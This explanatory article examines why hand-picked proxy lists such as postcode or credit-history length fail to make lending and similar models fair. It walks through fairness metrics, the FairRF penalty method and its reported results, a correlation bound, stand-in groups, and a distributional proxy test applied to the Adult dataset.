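# Why hand-picked proxy attributes are unreliable for making models fair

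## Proxies, and what it means for a correlation to shift

Banks, insurers, employers and public agencies use statistical models to decide whom to lend to, insure, interview or investigate. Such a model can treat a racial group, women or older people worse than others even when race, sex and age are not among its inputs, because other inputs carry much of the same information. To prevent this, developers often list suspect features, such as postcode and surname, and either leave them out or penalise the model for relying on them. Whether this works depends on how the model learns to use the features that are not on the list.

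Suppose a bank trains a model on its past loans. Each row of its data lists one borrower's income, postcode, length of credit history, type of job and existing debts, and whether the borrower repaid. Training sets the model's weights, the numbers that determine how much each input counts, so that the score matches repayment as closely as possible. The bank then lends to new applicants who score above a cut-off.

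A protected attribute is a characteristic on which the bank may not base its decisions, such as race, sex or age. In *Bias Mitigation Methods for Binary Classification Decision-Making Systems*, Waller, Rodrigues and Cocarascu (2023) say these attributes distinguish groups that historically had different levels of privilege but should receive equal treatment. Many papers call them "sensitive attributes", but Waller and colleagues use "sensitive" for both protected attributes and their proxies, so it helps to check what the word covers before comparing papers.

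A proxy is a feature, or a combination of features, that carries information about the protected attribute. The standard example, also used by Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues (2024) in *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination*, is postcode, which is a proxy for ethnicity where neighbourhoods are segregated. Sharma (2026), writing from inside the lending industry, points out in *Now You See Me Now You Don't* that length of credit history can be a proxy for age. A 22-year-old borrower, for example, cannot have a thirty-year credit history. Sharma also adopts Weerts and colleagues' distinction between simple proxies, where one feature reveals the group, and complex proxies, where several features reveal it only together. Hand-picked lists work much better for simple proxies than for complex ones.

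The obvious precaution is to delete the column for race and train on the rest, an approach called fairness through unawareness. The survey *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) says this reduces explicit bias but is generally insufficient because correlated features remain. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) attributes the failure to redundant encodings, which are ways of predicting the protected attribute from the other features. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) had already noted that such an encoding can have a discriminatory effect even if nobody knows about or recognises it. A list of proxies written from memory can therefore miss encodings that lead to discrimination.

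Redundant encodings can consist entirely of features that look harmless. In the chapter *Classification* of their textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning*, Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan give the example of visits to pinterest.com. In the United States, such visits correlated slightly with being female, too slightly to identify anyone's gender, but a browsing history contains many traces of that size. Suppose two groups are equally large, and each feature follows a bell curve whose average differs between them by a fifth of a standard deviation. Guessing the group from one such feature succeeds about 54% of the time. With 100 of them, independent within each group, the best guess is right 84% of the time, and with 400 almost 98%. Real features carry overlapping information, so accuracy rises more slowly than this as features are added, but it still rises.

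### Two ways to measure the gap

To see whether the bank's model treats two groups differently, one compares its decisions. The counts below are invented.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Would repay | 60 | 40 |
| Would repay and get the loan | 54 | 30 |
| Would default and get the loan | 6 | 6 |
| All who get the loan | 60 | 36 |

The demographic parity gap is the difference in the share of each group that gets the favourable prediction, $P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A) - P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid B)$. Here it is 60% minus 36%, or 24 percentage points. The equal opportunity gap is the same difference measured only among people whose true outcome is favourable, $P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A, Y=1) - P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid B, Y=1)$. Of those who would repay, the model accepts 54 out of 60 in group A and 30 out of 40 in group B, so the gap is 90% minus 75%, or 15 points.

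The two measures can disagree. A model that forecast repayment perfectly would lend to 60 people in group A and 40 in group B, leaving a parity gap of 20 points and an equal opportunity gap of zero. Hardt and colleagues criticize demographic parity for ruling out this perfect model. They add that a bank could satisfy parity by choosing borrowers carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, as long as it approved the same percentage of each. But measuring the equal opportunity gap requires the true outcome, and a bank never learns whether the people it turned away would have repaid. In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) consider the parity measure especially relevant in fields such as credit and employment, where reliable outcome data is hard to get.

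Both measures concern results, which US law handles mainly under disparate impact, where a neutral practice harms one group more without sufficient justification. Disparate treatment is a separate category that covers using the protected attribute itself or an intentional proxy for it.

### Proxy for the group, proxy for the outcome

"Proxy" has a second meaning in this literature. Developers often cannot observe the outcome they care about, so they train the model on a stand-in, which is also called a proxy. In *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018) imagines a company that wants to find good employees and measures this by how rarely they are late. If people with an immigrant background are poorer on average and live further from work, traffic and train delays will make them late more often, and the model will give them lower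 scores even if they do the job better. A health system that predicts medical costs to find its sickest patients has the same problem, because people who struggle to get treatment cost less than equally ill people who get it easily.

Lateness and cost are proxies for the outcome. They serve as the model's target, so removing inputs cannot fix them. From here on, "proxy" means a proxy for the group unless the text says otherwise. The two problems interact, because a model trained on a target that is skewed against a group can predict that target better by using whatever reveals the group.

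### Which correlation shifts?

Pearson's correlation coefficient is the covariance of two variables divided by the product of their standard deviations, $\rho = \mathbb{E}[(X-\mu_X)(S-\mu_S)]/(\sigma_X\sigma_S)$, and it ranges from −1 to 1. It measures only linear association, so a feature can have a correlation near zero with group membership and still predict it, for instance if people with very low or very high values of the feature mostly belong to the same group.

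Training a model does not change the correlations between the features themselves, so critics of proxy lists are wrong if they mean it literally when they say, as they often do, that correlations shift during training. The bank's data are a fixed table, and the correlation between its postcode and ethnicity columns is the same whether or not anyone trains a model.

Training changes the correlation between the model's predictions and the group. Suppose two inputs, rescaled to have the same spread, each correlate at 0.4 with membership of group A but don't correlate with each other. A model that uses only one of them produces scores that correlate with the group at 0.4. If the model adds the two with equal weight, the correlation is 0.57, and if it subtracts one from the other, the correlation is zero. The input columns are identical in all three cases, so their correlations with the group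 can't be used to tell which model the bank is running. For yes-or-no decisions, the correlation between predictions and group is closely tied to the parity gap, and one is zero exactly when the other is. The loan decisions in the table above correlate with group A at 0.24.

Deep learning models usually consist of an encoder, which turns the inputs into a representation (a set of internal numbers), and a decoder, which turns the representation into a prediction (Wan, Zha and colleagues, 2021, *Modeling Techniques for Machine Learning Fairness*). The encoder cannot add information about the group that the inputs lacked, but it can combine many columns that each correlate weakly with the group into one internal number that correlates with it far more strongly than any single column did.

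The claim that correlations shift draws heavily on *Improving Fairness in Graph Neural Networks via Mitigating Sensitive Attribute Leakage* by Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2022). Graph neural networks mix each person's features with those of the people connected to them. On a German credit dataset, some features that were initially almost uncorrelated with the protected attribute became strongly correlated with it after a few rounds of mixing. On a second dataset, called Credit, the correlations hardly changed, so the effect depends on the data. The shift here also comes from the mixing, which the bank's simple scoring model does not do.

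A representation can reveal a person's group without leading to predictions that differ by group. Weerts and colleagues distinguish proxy capacity, which is how well the protected attribute can be recovered from one or more features, from proxy use, which is how much the proxy drives the predictions. In their example, an algorithm could almost certainly read skin colour from a set of face photographs, but a system built on those photographs does not necessarily use skin colour to anyone's disadvantage.

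In *Structural Gender Bias in Credit Scoring*, Navya, Sreekanth and Uma Sankari (2026) trained twelve versions of a default-prediction model on 30,000 Taiwanese credit records, then trained separate models to guess each borrower's gender from the remaining inputs. The gender models reached an AUC of up to 0.65. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen member of one group scores higher than a randomly chosen member of the other, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The parity gaps of the default-prediction models were negligible. These results suggest that the data held some information about gender, but that the predictions barely differed on average between men and women. That more modest reading fits the figures better than the paper's conclusion that the models hide discrimination which ordinary audits miss, although the paper does report that age weighed differently in the predictions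 for women and for men.

Finally, all of these correlations can change when the population does, even if the model's weights stay the same. If the bank expands into a city where neighbourhoods are mixed, postcode will be a poor predictor of ethnicity there, while type of job may be a better one than it was in the bank's original market. Here even the correlation between a feature and the group changes, because the bank now has a different table. *Classification* treats it as a basic fact about prediction that a pattern found in one population may be absent in the next.

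### The argument against proxy lists

With those senses apart, the case against hand-picked lists runs as follows.

1. A proxy list names features that people already know, or believe, to go with the protected attribute.
2. The features left off the list usually carry information about the attribute too, often only in combination.
3. Training favours the weights that best predict the outcome. If the attribute helps to predict the outcome, and no permitted feature captures the reason more directly, those weights will draw on whatever traces of the attribute remain.
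4. What happens to applicants depends on the model's predictions, in the population where the bank uses it.

Removing or penalising the listed features therefore does not show that the predictions are independent of the group, so someone has to test whether the finished model's predictions still depend on it.

The argument depends mostly on the claim about training. Prince and Schwarcz (2020), in *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data*, give the best-known statement of that claim, which is that an AI denied the intuitive proxies will find less intuitive ones. They imagine a life insurer whose model charges more to members of a Facebook group about access to testing for BRCA variants, which are highly predictive of certain cancers. Membership predicts claims because it partly reveals genetic risk, but few people listing proxies for genetic information would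 have thought of it. Their argument applies only where the forbidden trait really predicts the outcome and the permitted data cannot capture that predictive power more directly, a condition people tend to omit when they repeat the argument. If the bank's other inputs already explained all the differences in repayment between groups, the model would gain no accuracy in training by reconstructing ethnicity.

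Lending data roughly fit the predicted pattern. *Beyond Aggregate Calibration* (2026) found that in US consumer loans from 2007 to 2018, removing income from the model still left gaps between income groups. Much of the disparity returned through the interest rate, and a smaller part through loan size and asset ownership. Income is not a protected attribute here, and the data contained neither race nor gender, so this result supports the mechanism more than it supports any claim about a protected group.

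Penalising a listed feature, instead of deleting it, can still leave the predictions correlated with the group. Zhao, Dai and colleagues (2021), who favour using such lists, prove a bound on this remaining correlation in *Towards Fair Classifiers Without Sensitive Attributes*. If the feature correlates with the group at 0.8 and training forces its correlation with the predictions to zero, the predictions can still correlate with the group at up to 0.6. With a feature at 0.95, the bound is about 0.31. It gets close to zero only when the feature is nearly a copy of the protected attribute.

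Estimating each person's group from the features and equalising predictions across the estimated groups can fail in a similar way, as *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression* (2026) proves by counterexample. For instance, if group B is a minority among applicants of every description, the most likely estimate for each applicant is group A. Predictions are then equal across the estimated groups because there is only one, even if they differ between the real groups.

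The argument would be weaker if removing a short list of features closed the gaps in predictions and kept them closed across models and populations. It would also be weaker wherever the remaining features carried little information about the group. Ceccon and colleagues have results on both points. Across their datasets, the AUC for recovering the protected attribute from the other features ranged from 0.68 to 0.998, so the amount of leftover information varies widely. They then corrupted the training labels, turning favourable outcomes in the disadvantaged group into unfavourable ones, and tested the models on uncorrupted data. On the Adult income data, where gender was recoverable with an AUC of 0.93, flipping all of those labels raised the equal opportunity gap from 0.08 to 0.55. On the Folktables employment data, where the AUC for race was 0.68, the gap rose from 0.05 to 0.09, which is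 within the noise.

When Ceccon and colleagues removed the features most correlated with the attribute, one at a time, the biased labels did less and less damage. This shows that removing proxies can help. But they used group labels to rank the features, and they kept removing features until a classifier could guess the group no better than chance. Someone working from domain knowledge alone has no such ranking and no way to tell when to stop.

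## Drawing up a proxy list and training against it

Proxy lists usually start from common sense and earlier studies. Zhao and colleagues, whose training method takes such a list as input, recommend both. They give the example of age, which is related to race in US prisons because a larger share of Black and Hispanic prisoners are young. A list made this way fits one protected attribute in one setting. A bank, for example, can learn little from prison statistics about whether age is related to race among mortgage applicants.

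Lenders have a more formal routine. For *The Fair Lending Model* (2026), Black, Bogen and colleagues interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and vendors in the US financial industry. Reviewers typically begin by checking a model's inputs for protected attributes and for features with no intuitive link to creditworthiness. They then check whether any other feature is highly correlated with a protected attribute. One regulator said that institutions often develop "green and yellow and red lists for variables". Models may not use red features, yellow features need further analysis, and green features have a clear and defensible relationship to credit.

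A feature's colour depends on how well the lender can justify it as well as on how much it reveals. Credit scores, for example, differ between demographic groups, but Sharma, who works at the lending company Upstart, notes that lenders have agreed to accept them. Lenders have not agreed how strongly a feature must be associated with a group to count as a proxy. They also rarely know applicants' race and usually estimate it from surname and address, so even the quantitative part of the review relies on these estimates.

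A model can pass this review and still approve one group less often. The law firm Relman Colfax, which monitored Upstart's model under an agreement with two advocacy groups, found no quantitative evidence that any variable was a close proxy for race, national origin, sex or age, but it did find approval disparities for Black applicants. Several permitted features could together have revealed race, or features that predict repayment could have differed between groups. Reviewing features one at a time can't show which explanation is right. Lenders seem to know this, since the ones Black and colleagues describe also test the outcomes of their riskiest models, such as those for underwriting and pricing.

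Once the list exists, a developer can remove its features from the model, penalise predictions that correlate with them, or use them to sort people into stand-in groups and equalise results across those groups.

Lenders usually remove a proxy feature, according to Sharma, and this reduces accuracy. Most of the lenders that Black and colleagues heard about also look for fairer models by "drop-one" analysis, removing one input at a time and retraining. This can miss two features that carry the same information, because dropping either one leaves the other in place. A less drastic option is to make the feature less precise. Sharma suggests that a lender could trim the length of credit history, so that a very long history no longer reveals an applicant's age but the feature still helps predict risk.

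### FairRF: penalising the listed features

The clearest example of a penalty built on a list is FairRF, short for Fairness with Related Features, which Zhao and colleagues proposed in 2021. It is now mostly of historical interest, and later papers tend to use it as a baseline to beat. (An unrelated method, *FairRF* (2026), has the same name.) The developer supplies $K$ listed features, and the model keeps all of them as inputs. Training then minimises

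$$\mathcal{L}_{cls} + \eta\sum_{j=1}^{K}\lambda_j R_j + \beta\sum_{j=1}^{K}\lambda_j^2, \qquad R_j = \Big|\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_{ij}-\mu_j)(\hat y_i-\mu_{\hat y})\Big|,$$

where the weights $\lambda_j$ cannot be negative and must sum to 1. The first term, $\mathcal{L}_{cls}$, is the ordinary prediction error. $R_j$ measures how closely the predictions $\hat y$ move with listed feature $j$, and $\eta$ sets how much the penalty counts against accuracy. The last term, controlled by $\beta$, stops all the weight from going to a single feature.

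Training starts without the penalty, until the model predicts reasonably well. After that it alternates between two steps. In one, the $\lambda_j$ stay fixed while gradient descent adjusts the model. In the other, the model stays fixed and a formula sets the weights:

$$\lambda_j = \max\Big\{0,\ \frac{c-R_j}{2\beta}\Big\},$$

with $c$ chosen so that they sum to 1. Suppose there are three listed features with $R$ values of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.8, and $\beta$ is 0.5. Then $c$ is 0.7 and the weights are 0.6, 0.4 and 0. The feature most closely tied to the predictions gets no penalty at all.

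This is odd, because Zhao and colleagues say that the weight should be large for features that correlate strongly with the group. The update can't do that, since nothing in the formula depends on the group. Their reasoning is that a good penalty should not cost much accuracy, and penalising a feature that the predictions hardly use costs little. They report the weights from a case study in which they chose features with a range of correlations:

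| Dataset | Feature | Correlation with outcome | Correlation with group | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Age | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.51 |
| Adult | Type of employer | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.49 |
| Adult | Education | 0.18 | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| Adult | Relation | 0.41 | 0.58 | 0.00 |
| COMPAS | Duration | 0.02 | 0.30 | 0.52 |
| COMPAS | Sex | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.27 |
| COMPAS | Decile | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.21 |
| COMPAS | Score | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.00 |

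"Relation" is by far the best single clue to gender here because its values include "husband" and "wife", yet it gets a weight of zero. Age barely correlates with gender but gets half the total weight. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the method favours features that correlate with the group but not with the outcome. That describes duration on COMPAS, but the simpler pattern in both datasets is that features more correlated with the outcome never get more weight. The weights have no such relationship to correlation with the group.

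Another problem is that the penalty $R_j$ is a covariance, up to a constant, so it depends on the units of the feature and the spread of the predictions. It can fall because the predictions become less correlated with the feature, or only because they are less spread out.

### What penalising the lists achieved

Zhao and colleagues tested FairRF on three public datasets, with lists taken from earlier analyses or domain knowledge:

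- **Adult**, about 45,000 records used to predict whether someone earns over $50,000. The protected attribute is gender, and the list is age, relation and marital status.
- **COMPAS**, 11,750 US criminal records used to predict reoffending. The protected attribute is race, and the list is sex plus two features, "score" and "decile text", in which earlier work had found racial bias.
- **LSAC**, about 65,000 law school admissions records used to predict who passes the bar exam. The protected attribute is gender, and the list is race, year and residence.

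Two of these proxies look weak in the case study, where age correlates with gender at only 0.05 on Adult and sex correlates with race at 0.07 on COMPAS. The COMPAS and LSAC lists also each include one protected attribute as a proxy for another.

The table gives their average results over five runs of a small neural network. "EO" is the equal opportunity gap and "DP" is the demographic parity gap, both computed from the model's predicted probabilities.

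| Training method | Adult accuracy | Adult EO | Adult DP | COMPAS accuracy | COMPAS EO | COMPAS DP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mitigation | 0.856 | 0.046 | 0.089 | 0.681 | 0.242 | 0.171 |
| Listed features removed | 0.801 | 0.124 | 0.071 | 0.595 | 0.205 | 0.185 |
| FairRF with expert list | 0.832 | 0.025 | 0.066 | 0.661 | 0.166 | 0.143 |
| Expert list, weights fixed and equal | 0.822 | 0.065 | 0.057 | 0.631 | 0.256 | 0.159 |
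| Expert list, one feature swapped for an unrelated one | 0.834 | 0.030 | 0.068 | 0.653 | 0.219 | 0.154 |
| Best single feature | 0.830 | 0.029 | 0.067 | 0.648 | 0.183 | 0.164 |
| Random lists of the same length | 0.830 | 0.041 | 0.057 | 0.637 | 0.226 | 0.161 |
| All features penalised | 0.835 | 0.035 | 0.068 | 0.651 | 0.235 | 0.168 |
| Penalty on the real group labels | 0.845 | 0.040 | 0.058 | 0.674 | 0.154 | 0.122 |

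Removing the listed features worked poorly. On Adult, accuracy fell by more than five points and the equal opportunity gap nearly tripled, from 0.046 to 0.124, although the parity gap shrank a little. On COMPAS, accuracy fell by almost nine points, and the changes in both gaps were too small to be meaningful given their run-to-run variation. On LSAC, accuracy fell from 0.805 to 0.763 and the gaps hardly changed. Without the listed features, the model can still rely more heavily on the remaining ones.

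FairRF did better than removal on every measure in all three datasets. On LSAC, it cut the equal opportunity gap from 0.042 to 0.023 and the parity gap from 0.016 to 0.007, while losing about one point of accuracy. On COMPAS, it did nearly as well as a penalty that used the real group labels. These results are the paper's best evidence for hand-picked lists.

It is less clear how much of the benefit comes from the experts' choices. On Adult, randomly chosen lists gave a smaller parity gap than the expert list (0.057 against 0.066) but a larger equal opportunity gap (0.041 against 0.025). On COMPAS, the expert list gave smaller gaps on both measures. Domain knowledge therefore helped in three of the four comparisons, but by only one to three standard deviations across a handful of runs. The random lists may have worked on Adult because the penalty bunched the scores together, which narrows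 the difference between group averages whichever features are listed, but Zhao and colleagues did not check this.

When the expert features had fixed, equal weights, the equal opportunity gap was larger than with no mitigation on Adult (0.065) and no smaller on COMPAS. The gains on that measure therefore depended on the automatic weights, which can drop the best proxies from the penalty. In the case study, Zhao and colleagues also chose $\eta$ and $\beta$ by a search that made sure the model was fair without losing much accuracy, and that search can't be run without group labels.

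Other researchers got much weaker results from FairRF. Kenfack, Ebrahimi Kahou and Aïvodji (2023), in *Fairness Under Demographic Scarce Regime*, ran the original code with its recommended settings on logistic regression and averaged seven runs. On Adult, the parity gap fell from 0.171 to 0.162, or 5%. Zhao and colleagues had reported cuts of 26% for their neural network and 42% for a linear model. The equal opportunity gap fell from 0.088 to 0.063, which is within the variation between runs. On COMPAS, the gaps barely changed, with parity going from 0.285 to 0.289 and equal opportunity from 0.325 to 0.319. The two teams started from quite different gaps, so their absolute numbers don't compare well, but the rerun suggests that FairRF's success depends heavily on the set-up.

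*Fairness without Sensitive Attributes via Knowledge Sharing* (Ni, Han and colleagues, 2024) also compares FairRF with newer methods, using figures from a 2022 paper by Chai, Jang and Wang. On COMPAS, FairRF's average gap in true and false positive rates was 25.7%, the largest in the comparison. The method Ni and colleagues propose, which needs no proxy list, had a gap of 17.5%. Ni and colleagues object that list-based methods require a careful choice of proxies and are hard to apply to images and audio, which have no named columns to choose from.

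### How much a good proxy guarantees

FairRF's mathematical guarantee is the bound from the previous section, and a short derivation shows where it comes from. Rescale the group $S$, the proxy $X$ and the predictions $\hat Y$ so that each has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If the proxy correlates with the group at $\rho$, the group splits into a part that follows the proxy and a remainder $E$ that is uncorrelated with it:

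$$S = \rho X + \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,E.$$

Now suppose that training makes the predictions completely uncorrelated with the proxy. Multiply both sides by $\hat Y$ and take averages. The term with $X$ vanishes, which leaves

$$\mathrm{corr}(S,\hat Y) = \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\;\mathrm{corr}(E,\hat Y).$$

No correlation exceeds 1, so the predictions can correlate with the group at up to $\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$, in either direction.

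Zhao and colleagues reach the same limit through geometry, by treating each correlation as the cosine of an angle. If the proxy has a correlation of 0.8 with the group, the angle between them is about 37 degrees. Predictions uncorrelated with the proxy are at a right angle to it, so they can be as close as 53 degrees to the group, which is a correlation of 0.6. Cook (2019) uses this geometry in *Nearly parallel is nearly transitive* to explain why two variables that each correlate with a third need not correlate with each other, though they do when the angles are small.

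| Proxy's correlation with the group | Highest possible correlation between predictions and group | Largest parity gap in a simple yes-or-no case |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.31 | 5 points |
| 0.8 | 0.60 | 20 points |
| 0.6 | 0.80 | 40 points |
| 0.3 | 0.95 | 70 points |

The last column applies to two equally large groups, a proxy that half of all applicants have, and yes-or-no decisions. At a correlation of 0.8, 90 of 100 applicants in group A and 10 of 100 in group B have the proxy. Suppose a bank approves 50 of the 90 applicants in group A with the proxy and all 10 without it. In group B, it approves none of the 10 with the proxy and 40 of the 90 without it. The approval rate is 50% both with and without the proxy, so the penalty is zero, but the bank approves 60% of group A and 40% of group B.

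The correlation between approval and group in this example is 0.2, far below the ceiling of 0.60. To reach the ceiling, the model would have to produce a graded score that follows the remainder $E$ exactly, which requires the unlisted features to reveal $E$. How much protection a list gives therefore depends on the features left off it.

In FairRF's own tests, the guarantee is close to useless. The strongest proxy in the case study, relation, has a correlation of 0.58 with gender, which would still allow a correlation of 0.81 between predictions and gender. Relation also had a weight of zero, so the penalty did not limit its correlation with the predictions. Among the Adult features with nonzero weight, the strongest proxy was type of employer, whose correlation of 0.14 with gender allows a correlation of 0.99 between predictions and gender. Any improvement on Adult must have come from something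 other than this bound.

Using several proxies can lower the ceiling. The same derivation works if $\rho X$ is replaced with the fitted value from a regression of the group on all the listed features. The ceiling is then $\sqrt{1-R^2}$, where $R^2$ is the share of the variation in group membership that the features jointly explain. Two proxies that each correlate with the group at 0.6, and not with each other, have an $R^2$ of 0.72 and a ceiling of 0.53, compared with 0.80 for either one alone. If they correlate with each other at 0.9, the second lowers the ceiling only to 0.79. Zhao and colleagues use only the strongest proxy in their version and acknowledge that the resulting range is usually not tight. Computing $R^2$ requires group labels, so a developer without them can't calculate the ceiling.

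These figures also assume that the penalty eliminates the correlation between the proxy and the predictions, but in practice it only reduces it. If a correlation of 0.1 remains, and the proxy correlates with the group at 0.8, the ceiling rises from 0.60 to 0.68.

Predictions can have zero correlation with group and still depend on it. Suppose everyone in group A scores 50, while half of group B scores 20 and the other half 80. Both groups average 50, so the score doesn't correlate with group. But if a loan requires a score of at least 60, nobody in group A gets one and half of group B does. A low correlation also doesn't determine the size of the equal opportunity gap.

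### Sorting people into stand-in groups

The remaining use of a proxy list is to replace the missing group label with a feature. In *Proxy Fairness*, Gupta, Cotter and colleagues (2018) suggest, for example, that a college without data on ethnicity could group applicants by last name and apply an ordinary fairness method to those groups. In their experiments, they added a fixed amount to a trained model's scores for each stand-in group, choosing the amounts to make results fair across those groups. They then measured the effect on the real groups.

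Their main fairness goal was "accurate coverage", meaning that the share of each group predicted to have a favourable outcome matches the share that actually has one. They also tried equal opportunity. The table shows the average error on test data, in percentage points.

| Real groups | Stand-in groups | Fairness goal | No correction | Corrected with stand-in groups | Corrected with real groups |
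|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business size | Number of photos | Coverage | 9.28 | 6.63 | 0.31 |
| 16 world regions | Chain or not | Coverage | 4.49 | 4.14 | 2.57 |
| Race (Adult) | Gender | Coverage | 3.73 | 2.23 | 2.14 |
| Gender (Adult) | Race | Coverage | 2.82 | 1.47 | 0.48 |
| Race (Adult) | Gender | Equal opportunity | 8.66 | 8.53 | 4.71 |
| Gender (Adult) | Race | Equal opportunity | 6.04 | 5.58 | 0.43 |

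For coverage, the stand-ins helped every time, and surprisingly much on Adult. Gender is a poor guide to race, yet correcting for gender reduced the error across races almost as much as correcting for race did. To check that this was not merely an effect of having extra numbers to tune, Gupta and colleagues chose the added amounts for accuracy instead, and the errors on Adult went up slightly. For equal opportunity, the stand-ins barely helped. Gupta and colleagues suspect that this goal is more fragile because it depends on how true outcomes are distributed within each group.

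More stand-in groups are not always better. In another experiment, the real groups were 24 languages and the stand-ins were 35 countries. The correction almost eliminated the training error but raised the test error from 24.0 to 25.3 points, because some countries had very few examples. Correcting for the languages themselves overfitted just as badly.

Gupta and colleagues also work out when a stand-in is safe. If every possible setting of the model's weights is a point on a map, one region contains the models that are fair to the real groups, and another contains those that are fair to the stand-in groups. Correcting for the stand-ins moves the model to the nearest point in the second region. If the two regions overlap, then under some simplifying assumptions about their shape and the training error, this move never takes the model further from the overlap. It may still make the real gaps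 worse if the overlap is far from the best fair model. If the regions do not overlap, the correction can harm both fairness and accuracy. So a stand-in is useful when correcting for it changes the model in the same way as correcting for the real group would, but a developer without group labels can't check this directly.

A developer who has group labels for some people can train a second model to predict everyone else's group and use its guesses as the proxy. *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression* showed how this can fail when the guesses are lopsided. In *Estimating and Controlling for Equalized Odds via Sensitive Attribute Predictors*, Bharti, Yi and Sulam work out exactly when it fails for gaps in true and false positive rates, assuming the group predictor is reasonably accurate. Equalising the rates across the predicted groups minimises the worst-case gap between the real groups if the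 predictor mistakes as many members of group A for B as B for A. If its errors are unbalanced, the worst-case gap is smallest for a model that treats the predicted groups somewhat differently.

Using predicted groups can work far better than a penalty on listed features. Kenfack and colleagues trained a predictor on group labels for a fifth of each dataset. It was right about gender 85% of the time on Adult and about race 72% of the time on COMPAS. Equalising outcomes across the predicted groups cut the parity gap from 0.171 to 0.009 on Adult and from 0.285 to 0.049 on COMPAS. In the same experiments, the penalty method FairRF left gaps of 0.162 and 0.289. FairRF used no group labels in training, so the comparison favours the predictor, but it also shows how much a modest number of labels can help.

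## Measuring which features reveal the group

A developer who has group labels for even a sample of people can measure how well each feature reveals the group instead of guessing. The usual screen gives each feature a single score and flags the highest-scoring features for review. Correlation is the most familiar score. Mutual information measures how much knowing the feature reduces uncertainty about the group, and it also detects nonlinear associations. A developer can also rank people by the feature and compute the AUC for group membership.

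Weerts and colleagues used mutual information to measure how strongly features in the Adult data are related to sex and race, on a scale from 0 (independent) to 1 (interchangeable). For sex, the relationship feature scored highest at 0.271, followed by marital status at 0.112 and occupation at 0.099. For race, native country scored 0.094 and no other feature exceeded 0.017.

Relationship reveals the sex of 45% of the people in the data almost perfectly, since all but one of the 19,716 people listed as husbands are male and all but three of the 2,331 wives are female. Its score of 0.271 looks moderate because it averages over everyone, including people with values such as "own child", which reveal much less.

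### Looking for the most revealing value

Sharma proposed the distributional proxy test, which uses the worst case instead of the average. It divides a feature into regions, finds the share of people in each region who belong to the group, and compares the largest share with a threshold. Each value of a categorical feature is a region, and for numeric features Sharma suggests equal-sized bins, such as tenths of the data. Upstart, the lender where Sharma works, funded the research and has applied for patents on the methods.

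The threshold has to depend on the size of the group. Let $\pi$ be the group's share of all applicants, and let $B$ be how many times more common a value must be inside the group than outside it before it counts as revealing. By Bayes' rule, having that value multiplies the odds of membership by $B$. Converting those odds back to a share gives

$$T = \frac{B\pi}{1-\pi+B\pi}.$$

Suppose $B$ is 19 and there are 10,000 applicants. If the group makes up half of them, a value shared by 950 members (19%) and 50 others (1%) is exactly at the 95% threshold. If the group makes up 3%, there are 300 members and 9,700 others. A value shared by 57 members (19%) and 97 others (1%) is again 19 times more common inside the group, but the threshold is now 57 out of 154, or 37%. To reach a fixed cut-off of 95%, a value would have to be about 614 times more common among members of this smaller group than among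 the other applicants.

With this adjustment, a value can be flagged even when most people who have it don't belong to the group. In the 3% example, 63% of them don't.

Sharma compared the test with standard measures on 10,000 artificial records, 20% of which belong to the group. In the "smooth ramp", the group's share rises steadily with the feature. In the "local pocket", the share is 83% in one tenth of the records, near the middle of the feature's range, and 13% everywhere else. The "rare value" occurs in 1% of records, and 83% of those belong to the group. All three features have a strength of 19, which puts them exactly on the threshold of 0.826.

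| Feature | Sharma's statistic | Correlation | AUC | Mutual information | Cramér's V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth ramp | 0.81 | 0.57 | 0.91 | 0.204 | 0.65 |
| Local pocket | 0.78 | 0.02 | 0.52 | 0.098 | 0.50 |
| Rare value | 0.74 | 0.16 | 0.51 | 0.009 | 0.16 |

Correlation and AUC miss the pocket almost completely. Sharma concludes that average measures in general work poorly on such features, but that is too strong for the pocket, where Cramér's V (a measure of association for categories) is 0.50 and mutual information also detects the link. The AUC is low partly because it ranks people by the feature's raw value. A decision tree that separated out the middle tenth would reach an AUC of about 0.70. The rare value is harder to detect with an average because it reveals a lot about very few people. No method of ranking could get its AUC above about 0.52.

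Sharma's own statistic is slightly below 0.826 in all three rows, so on average the test would miss features exactly on the threshold. At a strength of 40, it catches all three.

### What the test found in the Adult data

With $B$ set to 19, Sharma's test flagged relationship, one occupation and several native countries. These are some of the flagged values:

| Value | Group | Records | Share in the group | Threshold |
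|---|---|---|---|---|
| Husband | Male | 19,716 | 100% | 97.5% |
| Wife | Female | 2,331 | 99.9% | 90.4% |
| Private household service | Female | 242 | 94.2% | 90.4% |
| Native country Haiti | Black | 75 | 96.0% | 66.8% |
| Native country Philippines | Asian-Pacific Islander | 295 | 94.6% | 37.9% |
| Native country Japan | Asian-Pacific Islander | 92 | 57.6% | 37.9% |
| Native country Dominican Republic | Other race | 103 | 20.4% | 13.7% |

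Zhao and colleagues used an expert list of age, relation and marital status for gender on Adult. In these results, only relation has a flagged value. In this dataset, 89% of married people are male, but so are two-thirds of people overall, so being married multiplies the odds of being male by only about four. The list also leaves out occupation, which does have a flagged value.

Using mutual information would have meant selecting the wrong country. The United States has a higher score for Asian-Pacific Islander (0.035) than any of the flagged countries, although only 1% of people with it as their native country belong to the group. Its score is high because it is the native country of 43,832 people, and having it as a native country makes each of them less likely to belong to the group.

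The results depend on several of the developer's choices, including bin size. Small bins can reveal small pockets where one group is concentrated, but they also produce more false alarms. With one person per bin, the largest group's share is always 100%. To limit false alarms, Sharma compares the threshold with a cautious lower estimate of each share and leaves out values with fewer than 30 records. This excludes Laos, for example, whose 23 records are all Asian-Pacific Islander.

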